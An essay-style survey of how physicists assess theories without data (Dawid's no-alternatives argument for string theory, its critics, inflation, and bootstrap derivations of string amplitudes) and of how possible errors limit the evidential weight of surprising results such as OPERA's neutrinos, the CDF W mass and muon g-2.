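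Giudice discussed the cosmological constant in his 2008 essay, before the LHC produced collisions, and asked whether physicists could be sure the Higgs mass was not a similar case. He also recalled that Kepler had asked why there were six planets and found a beautiful answer, although the number had no deep explanation.

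## String theory and confirmation without data, 2006 to 2026

Particle physicists could use the LHC to look for supersymmetric particles, but they have no comparable experiment for string theory. Many theorists have still trusted string theory for decades. Since 2006 the philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that such trust can be reasonable, because facts about the search for theories can support a theory that nobody can test yet.

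String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. From a distance, each kind of vibration looks like a different particle, and one kind behaves like the graviton, the hypothetical particle that would carry gravity. Theorists value this because the usual methods of particle physics fail for gravity. They give infinite answers for how point particles attract one another at very high energies, and no finite number of measurements can remove the infinities. Strings avoid the infinities by spreading each interaction over a small region.

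*Strings from Almost Nothing* (Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to string theory, gravitons that collide at or below the Planck energy should produce particles with a specific pattern of high spins. But the Planck energy is about 10¹⁵ times the energy of a collision at the LHC, and Cheung, Remmen and colleagues expect no help from experiments in the foreseeable future, or perhaps ever.

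### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid set out three arguments in a 2013 book, *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. The no-alternatives argument starts from the fact that physicists have searched long and hard for another solution to the problem a theory addresses and found none. For string theory, the problem is to describe gravity and the other forces together, using the methods that worked for the Standard Model. The argument from unexpected explanations applies when a theory designed for one purpose turns out to solve other problems. In 1996, for example, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa explained the entropy of certain black holes by counting the string states that could make them up. The argument from past success is that similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests once experimenters could carry them out.

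Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, does not include elegance among the grounds for non-empirical confirmation. He points out that nobody has a clear way to measure beauty or simplicity, and that an argument from beauty alone includes no observation that beautiful theories tend to succeed. He has the same objection to relying on a famous physicist's gut feeling. He also doubts that a theory's power to inspire new mathematics counts in its favour. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found spaces with very many dimensions fruitful precisely because these spaces went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

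All three arguments depend on the number of possible theories. If only a few theories could fit the existing data, physicists would probably fail to find a rival, and the theory they found would probably pass its tests. It would probably also solve several problems, since there would be fewer theories than problems. Each of these observations is therefore some evidence that the possible theories are few, which makes it more likely that physicists have found a *viable* one. Dawid calls a theory viable if it is empirically adequate within some range, such as up to a given energy.

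Dawid thinks each argument is weak alone. Physicists may have found no rival because they were not clever enough. Past successes are weak evidence for a new theory that differs from the old ones, and a theory may solve extra problems only because they are connected at a deeper level, in a way that other theories could also exploit. But the arguments can support one another. If theories without known rivals have usually succeeded, it is less likely that rivals are missing only because physicists were not clever enough to find them. Dawid thinks string theory needs all three arguments, because it is so much harder than the Standard Model that the record of earlier theories may not apply to it. He concludes that the support can be significant but not conclusive, and says that such arguments have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science.

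### The Higgs boson as a precedent

Dawid's main precedent is the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964 and experimenters found in 2012. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, sets out the reasoning that made physicists so confident in between:

1. They needed quantum field theory to describe fast particles on atomic and smaller scales.
2. To get predictions from it, they needed theories in which a finite number of measurements removes the infinities.
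3. Such theories of the forces have a *gauge symmetry*, which means that certain changes can be made separately at every point of space and time without affecting the physics.
4. Writing in masses for particles such as the electron and the W spoils this symmetry. A field that fills space, and gives particles mass when they interact with it, preserves the symmetry.

Experiments had confirmed the theories that came out of the first three steps, the particles had mass, and nobody knew another way to reconcile the theories with that mass. Physicists then spent decades and billions of dollars finding the boson.

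Physicists' confidence in the Higgs mechanism was justified, but Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger note in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that it applied to the general mechanism and not to any particular version. There could have been one Higgs field or several, and the particle could have been elementary or made of smaller parts. A broad description has few rivals partly because it already includes many possible alternatives, and it also predicts less.

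Wolf explains that the inference was so strong because, without the Higgs mechanism, the Standard Model wrongly describes its particles as massless. The measured masses were therefore evidence that something like the Higgs mechanism was needed, which makes the best precedent for non-empirical confirmation look largely empirical. Dawid could reply that the masses did not rule out a mechanism nobody had thought of, so physicists still needed the no-alternatives argument to settle on the Higgs mechanism. That seems right, but string theory starts with less empirical support. No measurement shows that the Standard Model or general relativity fails without strings. The two theories conflict in calculations about energies that nobody has reached.

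Critics have also questioned whether the Standard Model's success can support string theory at all. Wolf reports Cristin Chall's objection that this counts the same evidence twice, since any successor must reproduce the Standard Model's successes anyway. Dawid answered that the success of a research programme is an additional fact, which neither the old theory nor the new one predicts. His answer is sound but incomplete, because a programme's record also includes its failures. The LHC's failure to find supersymmetric particles is one of them, because many theorists had expected those particles on similar grounds. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls it awkward to present general relativity and the Standard Model as theories that physicists endorsed for lack of alternatives. General relativity, for example, had a rival in Nordström's theory.

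In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the quantum gravity researcher Daniele Oriti argues that the record of theories trusted for lack of rivals should be judged by its success rate, not the number of successes. He says historians would have to show that the lack of rivals was the main reason for trusting each theory, and that theories trusted for this reason rarely failed. Some clearly did fail. Before 1915 astronomers had no satisfactory rival to Newton's law of gravity, and before 1956 hardly anyone considered a weak force that breaks mirror symmetry. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whom Oriti quotes, thinks such cases are so common that scientists should expect alternatives they have not yet conceived.

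### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger used probability theory to show that a failed search for rivals can support a theory. Their proof has four variables:

- T is the statement that the theory is empirically adequate.
- F is the statement that scientists have not found a rival, despite looking.
- Y is the unknown number of possible rivals.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which covers the problem itself, the scientists' ability and their resources.

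A rival has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. Changing the value of a parameter does not create a new rival, and two theories with identical predictions count as one.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Someone who already knew the number of rivals would learn nothing more about the theory from the failed search.
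2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals.
3. Having more rivals never makes a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. At least two different numbers of rivals are possible for which the smaller number makes the theory more probable and also, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search more probable.

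Let y_k be the probability of exactly k rivals, t_k the probability that the theory is adequate if there are k, and f_k the probability of a failed search if there are k, averaged over levels of difficulty. The assumptions then give

**P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = Σ y_i × y_k × (t_i − t_k) × (f_i − f_k)**

where the sum runs over all pairs with i smaller than k. Assumptions 3 and 4 prevent any term from being negative, and assumption 5 makes at least one positive. The left-hand side is therefore positive, which is the same as saying that F raises the probability of T. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that does without assumption 2. This helps, since a problem's difficulty could easily be related to how many solutions it has.

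Suppose there are either no rivals, with probability 0.3, or four, with probability 0.7. With no rivals the theory is certainly adequate. With four, physicists might have found any of five theories, so give theirs a probability of 0.2. Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If searchers would miss all four rivals 20 percent of the time, a failed search changes this to

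**P(T | F) = (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.328 / 0.44 = 0.745**

The table shows how the result depends on the searchers' chance of missing every rival.

| Chance of missing all four rivals | Probability of no rivals, after the search | Probability that the theory is adequate, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.682 | 0.745 |
| 90% | 0.323 | 0.458 |
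| 100% | 0.300 | 0.440 |
| Either 20% or 90%, equally likely | 0.438 | 0.550 |

In the last row, the failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard. The probability that the problem is hard, meaning that the search has a 90 percent chance of missing every rival, rises from 0.5 to 0.68, a factor of 1.36. The probability that the theory is adequate rises by a factor of only 1.25. A failed search can therefore support the view that a problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory, a weakness that Dawid and colleagues acknowledge.

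The theorem also allows for the possibility of infinitely many rivals, as long as this is not certain. A failed search has no effect on anyone who is certain of it, because they cannot learn anything about the number of rivals. Suppose a sceptic gives infinitely many rivals a probability of 99 percent and thinks the theory has no chance in that case. The remaining 1 percent is divided between no rivals and four as before. If the search has a 20 percent chance of missing every rival, whether there are four or infinitely many, its failure raises the theory's probability from 0.44 percent to 1.6 percent. The sceptic has to accept that the search supports the theory, but can still reasonably expect the theory to fail.

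The same paper proves that the expected number of rivals (the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities) can be infinite even for someone who is nearly sure that there are few. If the probability of k rivals falls off as 1/k², for example, the terms k × 1/k² = 1/k add up to infinity. Evidence can make an infinite average finite but not the reverse, because a result E can multiply the average by at most 1/P(E). This matters little for string theory, since a finite average can still be a trillion.

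### Whether the theorem assumes too much

Van Basshuysen (2015) argues in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument* that the proof begs the question. Assumptions 4 and 5 make a theory's probability depend on how many rivals it has, and someone who accepts only empirical evidence has no reason to grant this. Giving one theory among five a probability of 0.2 also treats known and unknown theories as equally likely, which is doubtful because scientists choose theories for reasons rather than at random.

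Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses have a probability of 0.1 each, and a background belief is true if one of the first five is correct. Evidence then rules out the first hypothesis, which lowers the probability of the background belief from 0.5 to 0.44. Van Basshuysen argues that this should lower the probability of the second to fifth hypotheses to 0.099, although they now have fewer rivals. But this counts the same evidence twice, because the fall from 0.5 to 0.44 already results from ruling out the first hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives each of the nine remaining hypotheses a probability of 0.111. Van Basshuysen's revised probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1.

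The general charge is harder to dismiss, because the assumptions are judgments, not theorems. Dawid gives the best answer to it in his 2017 paper. Anyone who trusts the next prediction of a well-tested theory also assumes that not too many theories fit the data so far, since otherwise it would be surprising if physicists had found the one that keeps working. Critics who rely on tested theories therefore already accept that the number of rivals matters, but they can still deny that physicists know how to estimate it where there are no data.

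Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that the argument can confirm a theory but objects that the amount of confirmation may be negligible. The rise in the example, from 0.44 to 0.458, is small. Menon argues that the confirmation is significant only with implausible prior probabilities for the number of rivals. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs for significant confirmation are plausible in a successful research field.

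A less contrived prior suggests that both are partly right. Suppose every number of rivals from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and with k rivals the theory has a probability of 1/(k + 1). The theory then starts at about 5 percent. If the search had a 10 percent chance of finding each rival, finding none raises that probability to about 26 percent. If the chance was 1 percent, the probability rises to only 7 percent. The effect can be large even with this prior, but only if the searchers were fairly good at finding rivals. Dawid's reply relies on the field's disputed record of earlier success to show that they were.

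### The Munich meeting

The argument reached a wider audience in 2014, when the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk called on scientists, in an article in *Nature*, to defend the integrity of physics. Dawid reports that one of their complaints was that "non-empirical confirmation" sounds as if a theory were established and needed no more tests. Physicists and philosophers met in Munich from 7 to 9 December 2015 to discuss "Why Trust a Theory?" In *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Hartmann (2016) answered Ellis and Silk by arguing that ordinary Bayesian confirmation theory can handle the no-alternatives argument, so science does not need a new method.

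Carlo Rovelli, who helped develop loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, made the critics' case in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He grants that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to decide which ideas to develop. He sees the danger in the two meanings of "confirmation". In the philosophers' sense, any supporting evidence confirms a claim, so meeting one Chinese person in central London confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. Rovelli says that some string theorists were "all too happy" to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation.

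Dawid answers that by "confirmation" he means only a rise in probability, and suggests that readers who dislike the word say "assessment" instead. He and others later adopted the term *meta-empirical assessment*. Dawid and Rovelli agree on the main point, that only experiments can establish a theory. But Rovelli overstates the contrast with tested theories when he treats the 5 sigma evidence for the Higgs as a 99.9999 percent probability that the particle exists. Sigma does not measure the probability of a theory.

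Scholars disagree about how much support string theory has. Rovelli says that string theorists predicted a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at CERN and light supersymmetric particles, and that all these predictions failed. He argues correctly that if success would have raised the theory's probability, failure must lower it. But how much it falls depends on how strongly the theory implied each prediction. Wolf notes, for example, that string theorists still dispute whether the theory allows a positive cosmological constant, which makes the observed positive value weaker evidence against the theory.

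The string theorist Joseph Polchinski estimated in his contribution that string theory had a 98.5 percent chance of being correct, or odds of about 66 to 1. In the example with four possible rivals, a failed search could raise the probability that high only if searchers had less than a 1 percent chance of missing every rival. Other evidence could also raise it, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that theorists are so good at finding theories of quantum gravity.

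Rovelli also objects to the premise that string theory has no rivals. Supporters of loop quantum gravity call their own theory "the only game in town" too, because they start from different assumptions. String theory looks unique to people who want to extend the Standard Model's methods to all the forces at once, but people who think a theory of gravity need not unify the forces, or that those methods fail at the Planck energy, see other possibilities. *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* (2016), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, objects to Dawid's examples rather than his concept. It argues that string theory does not need non-empirical confirmation, that supporters of inflation do not want it, and that the multiverse does not yet merit it.

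### Looking for rivals

Oriti thinks the no-alternatives argument is worse than weak. In his view, physicists always have several ideas about a problem, at different stages of development, and they conclude that there are no alternatives only by dismissing some as too undeveloped or as lacking a required feature. The claim therefore restates an earlier judgment, and physicists ought to examine the reasons for that judgment instead of counting its result as new evidence. Oriti also worries that the argument strengthens the existing consensus, because people who believe a theory has no rivals are less likely to fund or develop one.

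Oriti advises developing as many alternatives as possible, especially when experiments are scarce. Rivals can lead to tests that nobody would otherwise have imagined, and they make it easier to see which assumptions a favoured theory depends on. Dawid (2020) replies in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that his view is a reason to pursue alternatives, not to suppress them. The table supports him. If nobody looks for rivals, the chance of missing them is 100 percent and the theory gains no support, so string theorists who want to use the argument need other people to search seriously. But Oriti is worried about how people actually behave, which the theorem does not address.

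Frank Cabrera argued in 2021 that Dawid's arguments give reasons to pursue a theory rather than to believe it, and Wolf is sympathetic. This reading would remove most of the conflict, since hardly anyone denies that string theory was worth working on. Dawid had resisted such a move in 2017. He allows that physicists choose projects for many practical reasons, including their job prospects, but thinks the best reason to work on a theory is that it is probably viable. He adds that fundamental physicists want knowledge for its own sake, so even a probability is worth having, just as people value knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs.

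Dawid is right that a probability can be worth knowing. But physicists can justify decades of research on string theory by what they might learn from it, without estimating how many rivals it has.

### Inflation as a test case

Inflation is a better test of Dawid's method than string theory because cosmologists have relevant data but cannot yet use them to settle whether inflation happened. Wolf applies Dawid's three arguments to inflation one at a time, with mixed results.

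The strongest non-empirical argument for inflation is that it explains things it was not designed to explain. Guth was studying the cosmological effects of certain particle theories when he found that they implied a burst of expansion. Besides making space nearly flat, the burst would explain why the microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although in the older theory most of the regions the radiation comes from could never have exchanged light or heat. Theorists soon realised that inflation would also stretch tiny quantum fluctuations into the slight differences in density from which galaxies grew. They worked out the statistical pattern of these differences long before satellites measured it. The success of that prediction is also ordinary empirical evidence, so it does not show how strongly the non-empirical arguments can support a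 theory by themselves.

The no-alternatives argument is weaker for inflation, which has active rivals. In *ekpyrotic* models, the universe contracts slowly before it begins to expand, and this contraction, like inflation, makes it smooth and flat. These models need an extra field to produce the right density differences, and most need changes to the law of gravity to avoid instabilities. But they predict hardly any gravitational waves from the early universe, which fits the failure to detect any so far. Most cosmologists prefer inflation, but Wolf thinks it is too early to say there are no viable alternatives.

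Wolf disagrees with Dawid mainly about whether the past successes of other theories support inflation. Dawid and C. D. McCoy argued in 2023 that they do, citing the record of particle physics and the success of general relativity at distances far beyond those where physicists had first tested it. Wolf replies that those precedents were of a different kind. In 1930 Eddington showed that Einstein's static universe was unstable, so anyone who trusted general relativity had to expect a changing universe. Gravitational waves also follow from general relativity, and without the Higgs the Standard Model contradicted the measured particle masses. Inflation does not follow from an established theory, and the older Big Bang theory agrees with the data if the universe began in a very uniform and nearly flat state.

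Many physicists find such a beginning too special to accept unexplained. Wolf answers that nobody has a justified probability distribution for the ways the universe might have begun, which resembles Hossenfelder's objection to naturalness. Inflation explains more than the older theory, but Wolf regards this as a reason to pursue it, not as confirmation. He concludes that two of the three arguments are fairly weak. Detecting gravitational waves with the right properties could change this, because the older theory has no known way to produce them and most rivals would also fail to explain them. The case for inflation would then resemble the one for the Higgs, and it would again rest heavily on data.

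Wolf's test shows that Dawid's method can give an unfavourable answer, so it does not simply support whatever theorists already like. The test also shows that the answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Dawid and McCoy looked at the same history and drew a different conclusion because they counted looser precedents as relevant.

### Deriving string formulas from general principles

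A failed search is weak evidence because the searchers may have missed something. Since 2024 several groups have tried to do better, by proving that string theory's formulas are the only ones that meet certain conditions. They work with *scattering amplitudes*, which give the probabilities of the possible outcomes when particles collide. The best-known string formula is the Veneziano amplitude,

**A(s, t) = Γ(−s) × Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)**

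where s is the square of the collision energy, t describes how much momentum the particles exchange, both in suitable units, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers other than integers. It applies to open strings, which have two ends. A related formula, the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude, applies to closed loops of string and therefore to gravitons.

*A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (Cheung, Hillman and Remmen, 2024) derives the Veneziano amplitude from two main assumptions. The first is that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy as collisions become more energetic. The second is that, at certain values of t, all but a finite number of the exchanged particles cancel out. At t = −2, for example, the Veneziano amplitude becomes 1/[−s(1 − s)], so only particles at s = 0 and s = 1 contribute. The assumptions lead to far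 more equations than unknowns, so the existence of any solution would be surprising to someone who didn't already know about strings. If the amplitude is only required to vanish at high energies, a family of solutions with three adjustable numbers remains. Requiring the faster fall leaves only the Veneziano amplitude and fixes the masses of all its particles.

Theorists had noticed the cancellation in the string formula itself, so assuming it came close to assuming the answer. *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2024) used a similar assumption to extend the result to closed strings. In 2025 Cheung and colleagues replaced this assumption with a more general one. They proved that the contribution of very heavy particles must vanish at certain values of t in any consistent amplitude of the type they studied. They then assumed that this contribution vanishes only where consistency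 requires it and, again, that the amplitude falls extremely fast at high energies. Both string formulas follow from these assumptions, as does the linear relation between the particles' maximum spins and the squares of their masses that first led physicists to strings.

The weakest point of the 2025 paper is its assumption that there are no extra zeros, which it calls its "least conservative condition". Extra zeros would not be inconsistent. The paper also mentions an earlier uniqueness argument whose central assumption about zeros turned out to fail quite generally. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) gives another proof, but it needs a "stringy input", a condition taken from the known behaviour of string amplitudes.

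These proofs are better evidence than a failed search, because they rule out every rival that satisfies their assumptions, while a search can miss some. Rovelli's objection still applies to the assumptions. No quantum theory of point particles has amplitudes that fall as fast as the proofs assume, so this condition excludes the most familiar kind of rival from the start, and nobody has measured how gravitons scatter. The proofs also use an approximation that leaves out some quantum effects, and they cover collisions of only a few particles, so they do not single out a complete theory. A physicist who gives the assumptions a probability of 10 percent must give the string formula they imply at least 10 percent, but the proofs give no reason to start at 10 percent instead of 1.

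## How strong a surprising result must be, 2011 to 2026

String theorists lack data, but other physicists sometimes get data that contradict a well-supported theory and have to decide whether to believe the data. A high sigma is not enough to decide this, because the result may come from an unnoticed mistake.

### The limit that error sets on a Bayes factor

In the example of Kaufmann's electrons, possible hidden faults limited the Bayes factor to 5. Suppose now that an undetected error could produce a surprising result with probability 0.01 even if the accepted theory is right. The rival theory cannot give the result a probability above 1, so

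**Bayes factor = P(result | rival) / P(result | accepted theory) ≤ 1 / 0.01 = 100**

A chance fluctuation of 6 sigma happens about once in 500 million tries, but its rarity hardly matters when an error is 5 million times as likely as the fluctuation. The table shows the Bayes factor for a rival theory that predicted exactly the observed value. The last column assumes that an error is 1 percent as likely as the rival to produce that value.

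| Size of the surprise | Bayes factor if errors are impossible | Bayes factor with possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 90 | 47 |
| 4 sigma | 3,000 | 97 |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 | 100 |
| 6 sigma | 66 million | 100 |

If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for the accepted theory, a single 6 sigma result that shifts them by a factor of 100 leaves the theory favoured by 10 to 1. Physicists should then think there is probably an error, even if they have looked for one and found nothing. A second result with independent sources of error shifts the odds by another factor of 100, to 10 to 1 against the accepted theory. If the second experiment could share the first one's error, it shifts the odds much less.

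Physicists can also raise the limit by checking the first experiment. If their checks would catch nine out of ten possible faults and they find none, the probability of an undetected error falls to about 0.001 and the limit rises to about 1,000. Collecting more data with the same equipment raises the sigma but not the limit. The argument is weakest in its figure of 0.01, which is a judgment and may sometimes be too low, since all four experiments that contradicted the V-A theory in 1957 were wrong.

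### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which detected neutrinos under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, which made this a 6 sigma result. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) describes the method. The protons that produced the neutrinos left the accelerator in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when any one neutrino had set out. Instead, they compared the shape of the proton pulses with the arrival times of some 15,000 neutrinos. They also had to measure the 730 km distance to within 20 cm and synchronise clocks at both ends.

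Relativity had passed a century of tests, so the prior odds against OPERA's faster-than-light result were very high. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The supernova neutrinos had much lower energies, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other. Most physicists still suspected a mistake, and OPERA asked others to help find it.

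That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses so that OPERA could time individual neutrinos, which again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This answered doubts about the statistical comparison, such as those in *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011). But the new test used the same clocks and cables as the old one, so it could not reveal a fault in the timing.

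The team found two such faults that winter. A badly connected optical fibre had delayed the clock signal by 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos' journey look shorter. An oscillator also ran slightly fast, which made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds late. Cosmic-ray muons that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed the fibre problem. The measured time between the detectors had shifted abruptly in August 2008 and shifted back when technicians reconnected the fibre in December 2011.

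After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, used a separate detector in the same beam and also found agreement with the speed of light. The episode lasted about six months.

### The mass of the W boson

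The Standard Model predicts the mass of the W boson from other measured quantities, including the masses of the Z boson, the top quark and the Higgs. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration published a value 7 sigma above the prediction, using 4.2 million W bosons from the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago that had closed in 2011. The team had kept the result hidden from itself until the analysis was complete, and Chris Hays, one of the leaders of the analysis, said "the immediate reaction was silence" when they saw it (CERN Courier, *CDF sets W mass against the Standard Model*, 2022).

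Physicists took this result more seriously as a sign of new physics than they had OPERA's. Many already expected undiscovered particles, and a heavy one could raise the W mass slightly without contradicting anything well established. Theorists soon published many explanations. But measurements by other teams already disagreed with CDF, and newer ones have strengthened the disagreement.

| Source | W mass (MeV) |
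|---|---|
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| LEP experiments | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0, also at the Tevatron | 80,375 ± 23 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| World average without CDF, 2026 | 80,362.5 ± 7.7 |
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 |

Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, adjusted the results then available to a common description of the proton's interior. They found a 0.5 percent probability that chance alone would make the measurements disagree as much as they did. Without CDF's measurement, the probability was 91 percent. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026), which includes the new ATLAS and CMS results, gives 0.06 percent with CDF and 96.9 percent without it.

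The limit on Bayes factors applies to CMS as well as CDF. If each team has a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that could produce its result, the CMS result can at most cancel CDF's factor of 100. The ATLAS result then favours the lower mass by a factor of up to about 90. This factor is slightly too high because ATLAS and CMS rely on similar theoretical inputs, but the other measurements also favour the lower mass.

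Nobody has found a mistake in CDF's work. CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* (2025) reports that a member of the team used cosmic-ray muons to test how accurately the detector measured momentum, and that the test supported the stated precision. Physicists have therefore set the result aside without explaining it. This affects how well the measurements agree with the Standard Model, since the 2023 average that included CDF was 80,394.6 ± 11.5 MeV, almost 3 sigma above the prediction. But physicists set the result aside because it disagrees with other experiments, and that disagreement would remain even if the Standard Model made no prediction. After CMS published its result in *Nature*, one of its lead authors told Dumé (2026), in *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, that it was "just a huge relief to be honest".

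### The muon's magnetism

Physicists revised the prediction for the muon's magnetism and kept the measurement. A muon behaves like a magnet whose strength is given by a number g. Dirac's theory makes g exactly 2, and short-lived quantum fluctuations raise it slightly. Physicists measure the excess, a = (g − 2)/2, by storing muons in a magnetic ring. The muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to a. Because the weak force violates mirror symmetry, the most energetic positrons from decaying muons tend to leave along the spin, so detectors can track the spin.

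An experiment at Brookhaven measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment and found a value that was eventually about 3.5 sigma above the prediction. Fermilab then moved the Brookhaven magnet to Illinois, improved the experiment and confirmed the value. The gap grew to 4.2 sigma in 2021 and about 5 sigma in 2023. The table compares the final measurement with two predictions by an international group of theorists. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gives the first, and Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) updated it.

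| | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Distance from the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measured world average | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | |
| 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 5.8 sigma |
| 2025 prediction | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6 sigma |

Some of the fluctuations are difficult to calculate because they involve quarks, whose effects are too strong for the usual methods of approximation. In 2020 the theorists estimated the largest of these effects from experiments in which electrons and positrons collide and produce particles made of quarks. The alternative is a *lattice* calculation, in which theorists divide space and time into a grid and compute the quarks' behaviour numerically. According to *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026), the first lattice result precise to better than 1 percent was higher than the estimate from collisions, and brought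 the prediction within about 2 sigma of the measured magnetism. Other lattice groups then obtained similar values, and CMD-3, a collision experiment in Novosibirsk, also produced a higher value than earlier collision experiments. The 2025 prediction uses the lattice value.

Even with the smaller 2020 uncertainty, the gap between the 2025 prediction and the measurement would be less than 1 sigma, so the larger uncertainty does not explain the new agreement. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) concludes that one of the most prominent signs of physics beyond the Standard Model "has disappeared". The disagreement over the quarks' contribution remains. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026), Beltran, Conigli and colleagues calculated a smaller, related effect and found a 4.6 sigma disagreement with collision data that exclude CMD-3.

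Multiplying a factor of 100 from Brookhaven by another from Fermilab would have been misleading, although both measurements seem to have been right. Both teams compared their results with the same prediction, so repeating the measurement could not expose a mistake in the prediction. The probability of error has to include errors in the theory's auxiliary assumptions as well as in the experiment.

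### A welcome result that also failed

Physicists doubted OPERA's result because they did not expect it, but many cosmologists had hoped for the result that the BICEP2 team announced in March 2014, and they welcomed it. Using a telescope at the South Pole, the team reported a swirling pattern in the polarization of the microwave background. Gravitational waves from inflation should leave such a pattern, and the team gave the signal a significance of 7 sigma against there being no such waves. Some physicists celebrated it as the evidence for inflation.

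Dust in the Milky Way also emits polarized microwaves. BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, so the team could not use the signal's spectrum to separate the dust from the background, and had relied on uncertain estimates of how much dust there was. Critics raised these problems within weeks. In September the Planck satellite team, which had observed at several frequencies, showed that dust could account for the signal. A joint analysis in early 2015 found no significant evidence of gravitational waves.

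BICEP2 had detected a real pattern, and the 7 sigma figure correctly described how unlikely chance alone was to produce it. But the figure did not include the possibility that the dust estimates were badly wrong. A physicist who already thought inflation probable had less reason than usual to look for another explanation, but that prior belief did not make the evidence any stronger.

### Asking for more sigma when a claim is surprising

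Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma before they announce a discovery, mainly because they look for new particles in so many places that some large fluctuations are inevitable. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an old estimate by Arthur Rosenfeld that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. By chance alone, about 135 of these would exceed 3 sigma each year and about 3 would exceed 4 sigma, but only one would exceed 5 sigma every 35 years or so. ATLAS and CMS both saw hints of a particle at 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma, but these went away with more data, as *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) recounts.

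The physicist Louis Lyons thinks one threshold for every claim is too blunt. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, suggests different values according to how surprising and important a claim is, how many places physicists searched, and how far the result depends on hard-to-estimate errors. These are some of his suggestions, which he offered to start a discussion:

| Claim | Surprise | Suggested threshold |
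|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly, as the Standard Model predicts | None | 3 sigma |
| Muon magnetism differs from the prediction | Yes | 4 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Medium | 5 sigma |
| Supersymmetry | Yes | 7 sigma |
| Gravitational waves | None | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | More than 8 sigma |

Lyons is right that surprising claims need stronger evidence, which follows from Bayes' rule. He also shows that a fixed sigma threshold can mislead. Suppose the accepted theory predicts 10 events, its rival predicts 100, and an experiment records 31. This is more than 5 sigma above the accepted prediction, yet it favours the accepted theory by a factor of about 120 million because the rival's prediction was even further off.

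Later events fit his numbers poorly. The muon discrepancy passed 4 sigma in 2021 and then disappeared. Physicists accepted gravitational waves in 2016 at just over 5 sigma, partly because two widely separated detectors had recorded the same signal. A threshold of 8 sigma would not guard against a fault like OPERA's loose fibre, which would have produced a 12 sigma result if the team had halved its other uncertainties.

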